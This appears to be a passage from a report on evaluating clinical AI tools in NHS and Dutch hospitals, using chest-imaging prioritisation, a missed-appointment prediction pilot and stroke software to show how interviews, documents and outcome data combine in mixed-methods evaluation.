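Hospitals also tended to add AI to their existing ways of working without redesigning the service around it, and many lacked the data or expertise they needed. A supplier recalled that a prediction tool was not tried in cancer and kidney clinics because they had little or no data for it. An interviewee on the hospital side said that each new buyer wanted its own local evaluation, which frustrated companies that had already done one elsewhere. Local checks can be worthwhile because patients and equipment differ between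 hospitals, but repeating an entire evaluation at every hospital is expensive.

The remaining mechanism was financial, because companies had to pay for development and evidence long before they could expect any income from the NHS. One supplier kept providing its product for free after a pilot ended because it seemed a shame to switch it off. Those hospitals would look like successful adopters in a usage log, although they had never shown they would pay for the product.

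These problems can reinforce one another. If approval times are unpredictable, investors become more cautious and the company can afford less research. The next hospital then has less evidence and may ask for another pilot.

The four mechanisms are a plausible explanation, but the study could not test them, and Mozaffar and colleagues present them as an interpretation. Most importantly, they did not compare stalled products with products that spread. AI for stroke imaging spread across England even though it had the same regulators and a similar division of responsibilities. Comparing its history with that of a stalled product would help to show which obstacles are decisive.

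Two of the same researchers, Cresswell and Williams (2026), combined the AI Lab evidence with their evaluations of two earlier national programmes, which dealt mainly with electronic health records, in *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. Poor baseline data was a common problem across the programmes. The two papers are not independent evidence about the AI Lab, because they draw on the same 85 interviewees and 1,021 documents. The fact that the problem recurred in different programmes over 15 years is stronger evidence.

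### What three years of observation revealed

The English researchers studied the chest-imaging programme for several months, mostly before staff had used the AI. Kim, Romeijn and colleagues (2024), in *A holistic approach to implementing artificial intelligence in radiology*, followed a large Dutch teaching hospital from November 2019 to September 2022. Kim watched staff at work on 43 days, observed 30 meetings, held 18 interviews and collected 41 documents. Watching people work took up about 194 of the 228 hours of fieldwork.

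Because the study covered a long period, the researchers saw a product change after its introduction. In 2021 the hospital installed AI that finds and measures small growths in the lung. At first, radiologists received the results as a PDF that they could not correct. They asked for more control, and the hospital spent several months working with two suppliers so that radiologists could accept, reject or adjust each finding. After this change, radiologists were more eager to use the AI. Researchers who interviewed staff only in the first few weeks might have concluded that radiologists disliked the AI, when their main complaint was about the PDF.

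Kim and colleagues also saw work move between professions. The hospital had set up a group of nine radiographers and two technical physicians (staff trained in both medicine and engineering). The radiographers ran image-analysis software, including AI, and filled in parts of the report before a radiologist saw the case. If, for example, this cut a radiologist's time per scan from ten minutes to six but took a radiographer three minutes, a before-and-after comparison of radiologists' time would show a saving of four minutes, although the hospital would have saved only one minute of staff time. The change might still be worthwhile because radiologists are scarce and expensive, but AI would not have saved four minutes.

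The hospital also adopted a shared platform that sends each scan to the right AI product and handles much of the legal and technical work centrally. Installing a product took more than a year before the platform and a couple of months afterwards. This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that by then suppliers had more resources, the hospital's IT had improved and its staff knew more about the legal issues. The platform probably helped, since it replaced many separate contracts, but it cannot be credited with the whole reduction.

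Kim and colleagues chose this hospital because it was a pioneer with more than 15 AI projects under way. Its experience shows what a well-resourced hospital can do, and the researchers say a simpler approach may be enough for a smaller organisation. They list benefits such as a "substantial time reduction" in follow-up scans without giving the times before and after.

### Favourable documents and willing interviewees

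People often write documents to win money or approval, so a business case for an AI system is likely to emphasise benefits and make the timetable look achievable. Of the 41 documents in the Dutch study, 19 were public, including suppliers' brochures and blog posts from the hospital's own AI group.

An evaluator can still use such documents as evidence of what people promised. A manager told the AI Lab's evaluators that the initial business case had "promised a lot" but had not led to baseline measurements. The business case was a poor guide to the Lab's results, but it was useful for showing which promised benefits nobody had prepared to measure. Evaluators can check such documents against those written for other purposes, such as a list of project risks, which is less useful if it leaves out problems.

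The way researchers get access to interviewees can also create bias. The AI Lab's leaders commissioned its evaluation and supplied the first list of people to interview. Mozaffar and colleagues added people from their own contacts and from interviewees' suggestions. They promised confidentiality and did the analysis independently. Their interviewees included 14 suppliers and six former members of the Lab's staff, who probably had less reason to protect it. These steps reduced the risk of bias, although interviewees may recommend people who share their views. The researchers published serious criticism, which is reassuring about their independence, but readers can't tell from this whom they missed.

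Some studies have links to a supplier. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* reports interviews about lung-imaging software made by the company Aidence. An NHS award to Aidence funded the evaluation that included these interviews. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from hospitals that rejected or abandoned the software. The chest-imaging study had public research funding, although one of its clinical advisers sat on NHS England's oversight committee for the programme and another held shares in a company that makes lung-imaging AI.

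The English chest-imaging study may understate how badly hospital AI projects can go, because one of the two networks missing from it was having severe difficulties with its project and felt too stretched to take part. This gap is more serious than individual refusals, since nearly everyone the researchers approached took part, compared with 29 of 42 people in the Canadian hospital. The interviews also covered only six of the 66 trusts in depth, and willing participants may have been more positive than others.

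A small sample can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. One well-documented case is enough to show that incompatible IT can delay an AI project, but "seven of ten networks" does not mean 70% of hospitals. More interviews would help most if they were with people who had different experiences, such as night staff or staff at trusts that had dropped out. Ramsay and colleagues did not interview patients in this phase, so their study does not show whether patients minded the use of AI.

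### No estimate of effect

These interviews and documents cannot show how many cancers the AI found or how many days it saved. According to *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, studies of how staff introduce a technology complement studies of its effectiveness. Ramsay and colleagues took the same view and left costs and effects on patients to a second phase, described in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*.

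Documents can rule out some claims about the AI's effects without any statistics. If waiting times fell in March but staff did not use the AI until September, the AI's results cannot have caused the fall. Preparing for the AI might have, for example if the hospital reorganised its reporting service in advance. However, the order of events cannot show how much of a later improvement the AI caused.

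Interviewees' explanations also need testing. Staff in the chest-imaging programme believed that a dedicated project manager made a large difference, and their accounts of missed tasks and confused responsibilities make this credible. But trusts that could afford a project manager may also have had better IT and more staff. The same confounding problem affects comparisons of patients. Researchers could test the idea by comparing how long trusts with and without a project manager took to get from contract to first use, after allowing for differences in their IT. The programme's 66 trusts may vary enough to make that comparison worthwhile.

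## Combining outcome data with documents and interviews

A mixed-methods evaluation collects numbers and qualitative evidence and uses each to interpret the other. Interviews and fieldwork take time, so they should be able to change what a reader concludes from the numbers. In several evaluations in England they changed those conclusions, often by showing that staff were not using the AI as its buyers had expected.

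### The steps between the software and the patient

Evaluators often begin with a theory of change, which lists the steps by which a tool should alter the outcome. For software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, the list might be:

1. The software flags X-rays that may show cancer.
2. A radiologist reports on them sooner.
3. The patients have CT scans sooner.
4. Doctors diagnose the cancers sooner.
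5. Treatment starts earlier and more patients survive.

Once evaluators have a theory of change, they can look for evidence on each step. In England's AI Award programme, evaluators had two months to refine their theories of change with suppliers, hospital staff and patient representatives, according to NHS England.

The LungIMPACT trial tested this sequence at five NHS trusts. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that moving suspicious X-rays up the list had no significant effect on the time to a lung cancer diagnosis. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. An evaluator who measured only reporting times would have called the software a success, so the evaluation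 needed to measure time to diagnosis as well.

The trial did not change the rest of the patient's care. If a hospital's next available CT appointment is ten days away, a report that arrives 13 hours sooner will bring the scan forward by a day at most. Interviews with the staff who book scans could show whether the wait for appointments was the obstacle.

Interviews are less reliable for judging whether patients moved through care faster because of the AI. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, NHS staff who had used X-ray prioritisation thought it had largely succeeded in shortening the wait for a CT scan. The two patients with lung cancer who were interviewed had both been scanned within days, but neither they nor the staff could know how long the wait would have been without the software. LungIMPACT's control group provides much better evidence on that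 question, although waits at another hospital could differ.

### Calls to patients who might miss appointments

In March 2024, a large NHS trust began a pilot of a model that predicts which outpatients will miss their appointments. The trust had bought the model from a US supplier, and its weights were then adjusted using about 18 months of the trust's records. Office staff received a list of patients sorted by risk and were supposed to phone those at highest risk first, to check that they were coming and offer help such as transport or an interpreter.

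In *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025) compared missed appointments during the pilot with those in the previous six months. They also watched staff make the calls and wrote 30 sets of field notes. Nine outpatient services volunteered for the first phase, from March to June. Four took part in the second, from August to the start of November, including one new service.

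| Service | Missed before the pilot | First phase (share of patients called) | Second phase (share of patients called) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.5% | 9.4% (16%) | Did not take part |
| 5 | 9.2% | 8.9% (25%) | 9.7% (29%) |
| 7 | 10.0% | 7.2% (39%) | 10.3% (8%) |
| 8 | 11.3% | 10.9% (3%) | Did not take part |
| 9 | 20.4% | 22.2% (14%) | 19.1% (34%) |
| 10 | 13.3% | Did not take part | 14.1% (27%) |

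The falls at services 4, 7 and 8 in the first phase were statistically significant, as was the fall at service 9 in the second. The four services missing from the table had no significant fall. Services 4, 7 and 8 were running other measures against missed appointments at the same time.

At service 8, the calls probably explain little of the improvement, because staff called only 3% of patients. If those patients had an average risk of missing their appointments (11.3%) and every call worked, the rate of missed appointments would have fallen by 0.03 × 11.3 = 0.3 points, less than the recorded 0.4. If staff had called only patients with a 30% risk, the calls would have had to prevent almost half of those patients' missed appointments to produce the recorded fall.

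Service 9's results are also weaker than they look. Laverty and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a fall in non-attendance, because they assumed that the calls could not make attendance worse. The first-phase rise at service 9 therefore has a p-value of 1.00. In an ordinary two-sided test, its p-value would be 0.01 or less, while the p-value for the later fall would be about 0.1. Reminder calls are unlikely to have caused the rise, so something else probably raised the rate by nearly two points. Factors unrelated to the calls could also explain the later fall of 1.3 points.

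The most encouraging figures come from service 7, where missed appointments fell when staff called 39% of patients and returned to the old level when they called 8%. A manager there said long-term staff sickness had made the work less effective. If sickness caused the drop in calls, the drop had little to do with how reliable the patients were, which makes the comparison between the phases more informative. But the second phase overlapped with the summer holidays, when more people miss appointments, and service 1 also called 39% of patients with no clear improvement.

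The field notes show that "called" often meant a quick reminder, sometimes as short as 20 seconds, with no offer of help. Most staff did not use the script. One member of staff said they had not signed up to work in a call centre. Others did not know how to book transport or an interpreter, and some could not rebook an appointment themselves. The trust's business case had assumed the work would need no extra resources, because staff were already phoning patients.

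The computer system recorded a 20-second reminder the same way as a conversation about transport. The pilot therefore tested something closer to brief reminders than to the support its designers had planned. A reader with only the attendance figures might have concluded that offering help doesn't work.

The observers also noticed staff avoiding some patients, including those whose names did not look British. An analyst comparing patients who got a call with those who did not would have been comparing groups that staff had chosen partly by how easy they expected the conversation to be. Patients who needed an interpreter may have been among the least likely to get help, and the analyst could not have detected this from the overall attendance rate.

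Many calls gave patients a chance to cancel or reschedule, and some patients said they had already tried and failed to do so. Cancellations can lower the rate of missed appointments without the clinic seeing more patients. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients would have missed their appointments and a call leads three of them to cancel. If the trust doesn't count cancelled appointments, patients miss 7 of the remaining 97, or 7.2%, the same rate as at service 7. The clinic still sees only 90 patients unless staff give the free slots to someone else. Some managers used the lists to refill slots, so an evaluator should count patients seen as well as appointments missed.

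The evaluators could not tell from watching staff whether the model's predictions were accurate, and they did not test this. At service 10, missed appointments rose from 4.6% to 7.1% among low-risk patients, but fell from 16.2% to 13.8% in the medium-risk group and from 32.4% to 30.7% in the high-risk group. Staff had called more of the medium-risk and high-risk patients, so the calls may have helped. But the same pattern would appear if the scores had become less accurate, because each group would then contain more patients who belonged in another.

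### Separating the parts of the stroke software

Comparing English hospitals with and without Brainomix's stroke software gave an estimate of about one extra thrombectomy per 100 stroke patients. That estimate covers everything the software did, including remote viewing of the scans, which could speed up a transfer even if nobody looked at the AI's result.

The evaluators therefore asked clinicians which parts of the software they found useful and why. NHS England reports that the qualitative work allowed the evaluators to separate the AI's effect from that of image sharing, but gives no figure for either. Interviews can show that both parts mattered, or that doctors rarely used one of them, but they can't easily show how many of the extra thrombectomies were due to each. For example, even if a specialist says that seeing the scan on a phone led to a quick transfer, the AI may have prompted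 the call.

Hospital documents such as IT specifications could help to estimate the AI's effect numerically, because they might show which hospitals already had remote viewing before the software arrived. At those hospitals, the AI would be the main new feature, while at the others both features would be new. If thrombectomy rose only where remote viewing was new, image sharing would be the more likely cause. An equal rise in both groups would favour the AI. This comparison would need similar staffing and transfer arrangements in the two groups.

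The doubling in thrombectomy, or even the smaller controlled estimate, could overstate the benefit to a hospital that already shares its scans and is deciding whether to pay for the AI.

### When clinicians did not use the output

In the AI Award's abandoned comparison of hospitals with and without a chest-image tool, the two hospitals recruited to use the tool sent the supplier fewer images than expected. Feedback revealed that clinicians were not using the results to guide care. Without it, the shortfall could have been put down to a technical fault or fewer eligible patients. If the evaluators had gone ahead and found no change in patients' outcomes, a reader could easily have blamed the model.

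The redesigned study compared the tool's past output with doctors' assessments and linked both to what happened to the patients. The evaluators also planned to ask 60 clinicians how they would use the tool, including what they would do if they disagreed with its output. The answers would help the evaluators estimate whether the tool was worth its cost.

This was a reasonable way to rescue the project, but the new evidence answers a different question. Clinicians who say they would act on a warning may not do so during a busy shift, just as the missed-appointments staff mostly did not use their script. NHS England warns that switching to past records may also mean an evaluation does not meet the needs of bodies such as NICE, so it may need further work later.

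### What the Veye interviews predict

Veye Lung Nodules is AI software that finds and measures nodules, small growths in the lung, on CT scans. In 2022, researchers interviewed 39 people about it, including 22 clinicians and other hospital staff. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* reports that radiologists generally found the software easy to use and thought it made their work faster. The quantitative part of the evaluation was still under way when the interview findings appeared in 2023.

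The interviews are weak evidence that Veye saved time overall. Another 27 clinicians did not reply. Most of the clinicians interviewed had used the software regularly in lung cancer screening, whereas the evaluation was mainly about routine hospital scans. None of the 12 patients interviewed had direct experience of the software.

Interviews can help evaluators decide what to measure. One radiographer thought that precise measurements could spare some patients an unnecessary follow-up. A consultant worried that less experienced doctors would follow up harmless nodules that the Veye software had marked. Suppose experienced radiologists order 20 fewer follow-up scans because of Veye and less experienced ones order 20 more. The total would not change, so an evaluator who looked only at that would miss both effects. The interviews give a reason to analyse the two groups separately.

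Documents and interviews also suggest where time savings might be absent. A trainee radiologist on call said that urgent scans sometimes needed reading before Veye had finished, so the old method was still quicker. At another site, a system upgrade caused a configuration problem that made the software perform worse. An analyst who knew the date of the upgrade could check whether the results changed then, instead of averaging the good and bad months together.

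### The second phase of the chest-imaging evaluation

The first phase of the chest-imaging evaluation covered buying the AI and preparing to use it. For the second, the researchers planned detailed studies of three trusts and shorter ones of up to nine more. According to *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, they would interview staff and patients, observe meetings and read documents such as risk assessments and local audits. They would also use national records to compare 63 trusts that had introduced the AI with other trusts, allowing for the different starting dates.

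Under the plan, the researchers could not adjust for other efforts to clear backlogs at the comparison trusts, a gap that interviews might partly fill. Interviews at the AI trusts could reveal similar efforts there, but someone would also have to interview people at the comparison trusts to learn how much those trusts had changed.

Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports that, where the researchers could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of images with a high suspicion of cancer. Suspected cancers were more likely than less urgent images to have a report within 24 hours, but radiologists may already have been putting many of them first before the AI arrived.

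Some trusts followed up more patients after introducing the AI and others followed up fewer. The team did not know why, but suggested that differences in backlogs, staffing and precautions against AI errors might explain it. Results were better where CT capacity was not a major problem. This fits the theory of change, since a faster X-ray report helps little if the patient then waits for a CT scan. It could also reflect better management at those trusts, which might have improved results without AI.

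Staff and patients were generally positive about the AI, and staff valued it as a second pair of eyes. This is good evidence that staff found it acceptable, but it doesn't show whether patients did better. The researchers regarded the longer-term effects as untested.

Interviews can change how a favourable cost result is interpreted. Costs were lower with the AI than in the period just before it, and there was a negligible gain in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. The case for the AI therefore rests mainly on lower costs, but other changes between the two periods could also have reduced them. The setup cost figures also had gaps because trusts reported them afterwards. The team learned that some staff had taken on project work on top of their normal jobs or had left those jobs temporarily. If the figures omit that work, they understate the cost of the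 AI.

Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG, reports that the programme's turnaround time for abnormal cases fell from around eight days to four. The first phase had found that some trusts were cutting backlogs before the AI went live, so the AI may account for only part of the fall. LungIMPACT's fall of 13 hours is much smaller, although the two figures may cover different kinds of X-ray.

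### When to collect each kind of evidence

Evaluators should read the documents before they analyse outcomes, because they need the go-live dates and a list of other changes to choose which periods to compare. Early interviews can identify outcomes that the first plan missed, such as cancelled appointments. Interviews are also better done before anyone knows the result, because a nurse who has heard that deaths did not fall may remember more faults in the alert than one who has not.

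Some questions arise only from the results, so evaluators need time for follow-up interviews. If attendance improves at only one clinic, they can ask its staff what they did differently. They should keep these answers separate from those collected before the results were known, because both the interviewer and the staff now know what needs explaining.

In the second phase of the chest-imaging evaluation, the researchers planned to collect both kinds of evidence at the same time. They wrote interview questions on subjects that mattered to the statistical analysis, chose some analyses to follow up what interviewees said, and scheduled weekly meetings to compare findings. This approach lets researchers quickly use each kind of evidence to correct the other, but an interviewer who hears the latest figures each week may start looking for accounts that fit them.

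The missed-appointments team also shared early findings with the trust every week. After the first phase, an analyst recommended calling patients three days before the appointment, and the trust gave staff clearer procedures. This feedback was useful to the trust, but it meant the two phases tested somewhat different programmes. Evaluators who give advice during a study should record the date of each resulting change.

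### An alert that nurses seldom opened

Suppose a second invented hospital introduces an alert for patients at risk of dying. In both the year before and the year after, it admits 20,000 patients and 600 die. The alert flags 2,000 patients, half by day and half at night. Nurses open 500 of the daytime alerts and 100 of the nighttime alerts, or 30% overall.

The evaluators interview 12 night nurses. Several say that they stopped opening alerts because one doctor covers all the wards and cannot come any sooner. Others say that they had usually called the doctor already. Researchers often set numbers and explanations side by side in a table called a joint display:

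| Subject | Number | What the interviews add | What the evidence supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 300 of the 2,000 flagged patients died, as did 300 of the other 18,000 | Some nurses already knew which patients were ill | The model picks out patients at high risk | Whether it warns staff early enough, or tells them anything new |
| Its use | Nurses opened 50% of alerts by day and 10% at night | Night nurses saw little point in opening them | Few patients could have benefited at night | How common each reason was, and what staff did after opening an alert |
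| The outcome | 600 deaths in each year | Nothing about how many patients would have died without the alert | The programme had no obvious effect on deaths | Whether the alert prevented some deaths, or would do so if nurses used it more |

The figure of 30% says nothing about the model's accuracy. Nurses can ignore a good warning, and they can open a useless one.

The unchanged death count is less informative because nurses opened only 600 of the 2,000 alerts. If responding to an alert prevents 3 deaths per 100 flagged patients, those 600 opened alerts would prevent 18 deaths. But the 95% interval for the difference between the two years due to chance alone runs from about 67 fewer deaths to 67 more. Even if nurses had opened all 2,000 alerts and prevented 60 deaths, the hospital might not have been able to distinguish that reduction from chance. The unchanged count is also compatible with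 the alert having no effect.

The interviews do not support the conclusion that the alert works and the night staff are to blame. If nurses had already called the doctor, ignoring the alert was sensible. If no doctor could come, making nurses open every alert would add to their work without helping the patients.

### Stating what each explanation predicts

Critics of mixed-methods evaluation object that researchers can always find an explanation once they know the result. Suppose an AI system appears to help at two hospitals but not at a third, and the evaluators list ten yes-or-no features of each hospital, such as whether it had a project manager. If a coin toss decided whether each hospital had each feature, there would be a 74% chance that both successful hospitals shared at least one feature that the third lacked. The evaluators could then find staff who sincerely believe that this feature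 made the difference.

With nine hospitals and the same ten features, the chance of a perfect match falls to about 2%. Studying more hospitals helps, but evaluators can also write down what each explanation predicts before they look at the relevant data. In the second invented hospital, the list might be:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The alert helps when nurses open it | By day, flagged patients see a doctor sooner than similar patients did the year before, with little change at night |
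| Nurses already know who is ill | Nurses had usually called a doctor before the alert appeared |
| There are too few doctors at night | Opening an alert at night does not bring a doctor sooner, except on nights when a second doctor is working |
| The alert comes too late | Most flagged patients were already receiving treatment when it appeared |

The evaluators can find similar patients from the year before by running the model on the old records and seeing whom it would have flagged. More than one explanation may be true. Predictions are useful when they differ between explanations. All four explanations are compatible with an unchanged number of deaths at night, so that result would not help the evaluators choose between them.

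The table uses doctors' arrival times because deaths are too rare for this test. If every 100 opened alerts prevented 3 deaths, the alert would prevent 15 deaths by day and 3 at night, a difference of 12. Chance could shift that difference by about 44 deaths in either direction. Arrival times are available for far more patients and come sooner after the alert, so a real effect should be easier to see.

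Evaluators may find something they had not thought to list in advance, such as staff avoiding patients because of their names. They should report it as a discovery made during the study, then test it on later months or at another site. For example, the chest-imaging team could test the role of CT capacity by using documents to classify trusts as having short or long CT waits, without looking at their results, and then checking whether AI helped more where waits were short. Ideally, it would use trusts that had not suggested the idea.

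### Cost, delay and excuses for a null result

Interviews and fieldwork can delay an evaluation. The second phase of the chest-imaging evaluation reported in March 2026, nearly three years after NHS England announced the fund. Managers who had to renew contracts before then could not use its findings. The first phase gave them earlier advice on introducing AI but did not establish whether AI helped patients.

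A smaller study can find serious problems much sooner. In the first week of the missed-appointments pilot, an observer saw that a staff member did not know what to press when a patient failed to answer. NHS England advises checking use and data quality at least every three months. A hospital with little money could start with the usage log, a dated list of other changes and a few interviews, including some with night staff.

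A more difficult objection is that interviews can provide an excuse for every disappointing result. Staff can nearly always point to poor training, slow computers or a shortage of people. Supporters of a tool may accept those explanations when the result is null, but not look for other explanations when it is good. Laverty and colleagues were more even-handed, since they also warned that other measures could explain the improvements.

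A programme that fails because of low use has still failed. If the second invented hospital is deciding whether to keep paying for the alert as its nurses now use it, the unchanged deaths and the 30% figure both count against renewal. A second attempt may be justified if the hospital can fix the reason for low use and includes the cost of the fix in its decision. An extra night doctor, for example, could cost more than the alert software and might save lives without the software.

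The trust in the missed-appointments study tried again despite the mixed results. It paid for continued access to the model, changed the training and gave services a calculator for the staff time they would need. It also let services choose whether to take part, which should avoid forcing the work on teams that cannot do it. But the services that volunteer may already be improving, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the effect of the calls.

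Before a second attempt, the managers should state how much use would make the test fair and what result would lead them to stop. The second invented hospital could add a night doctor, aim for nurses to open 70% of alerts, and continue only if flagged patients see a doctor at least 20 minutes sooner. If nurses reach 70% and doctors still come no sooner, low use would not explain the result.
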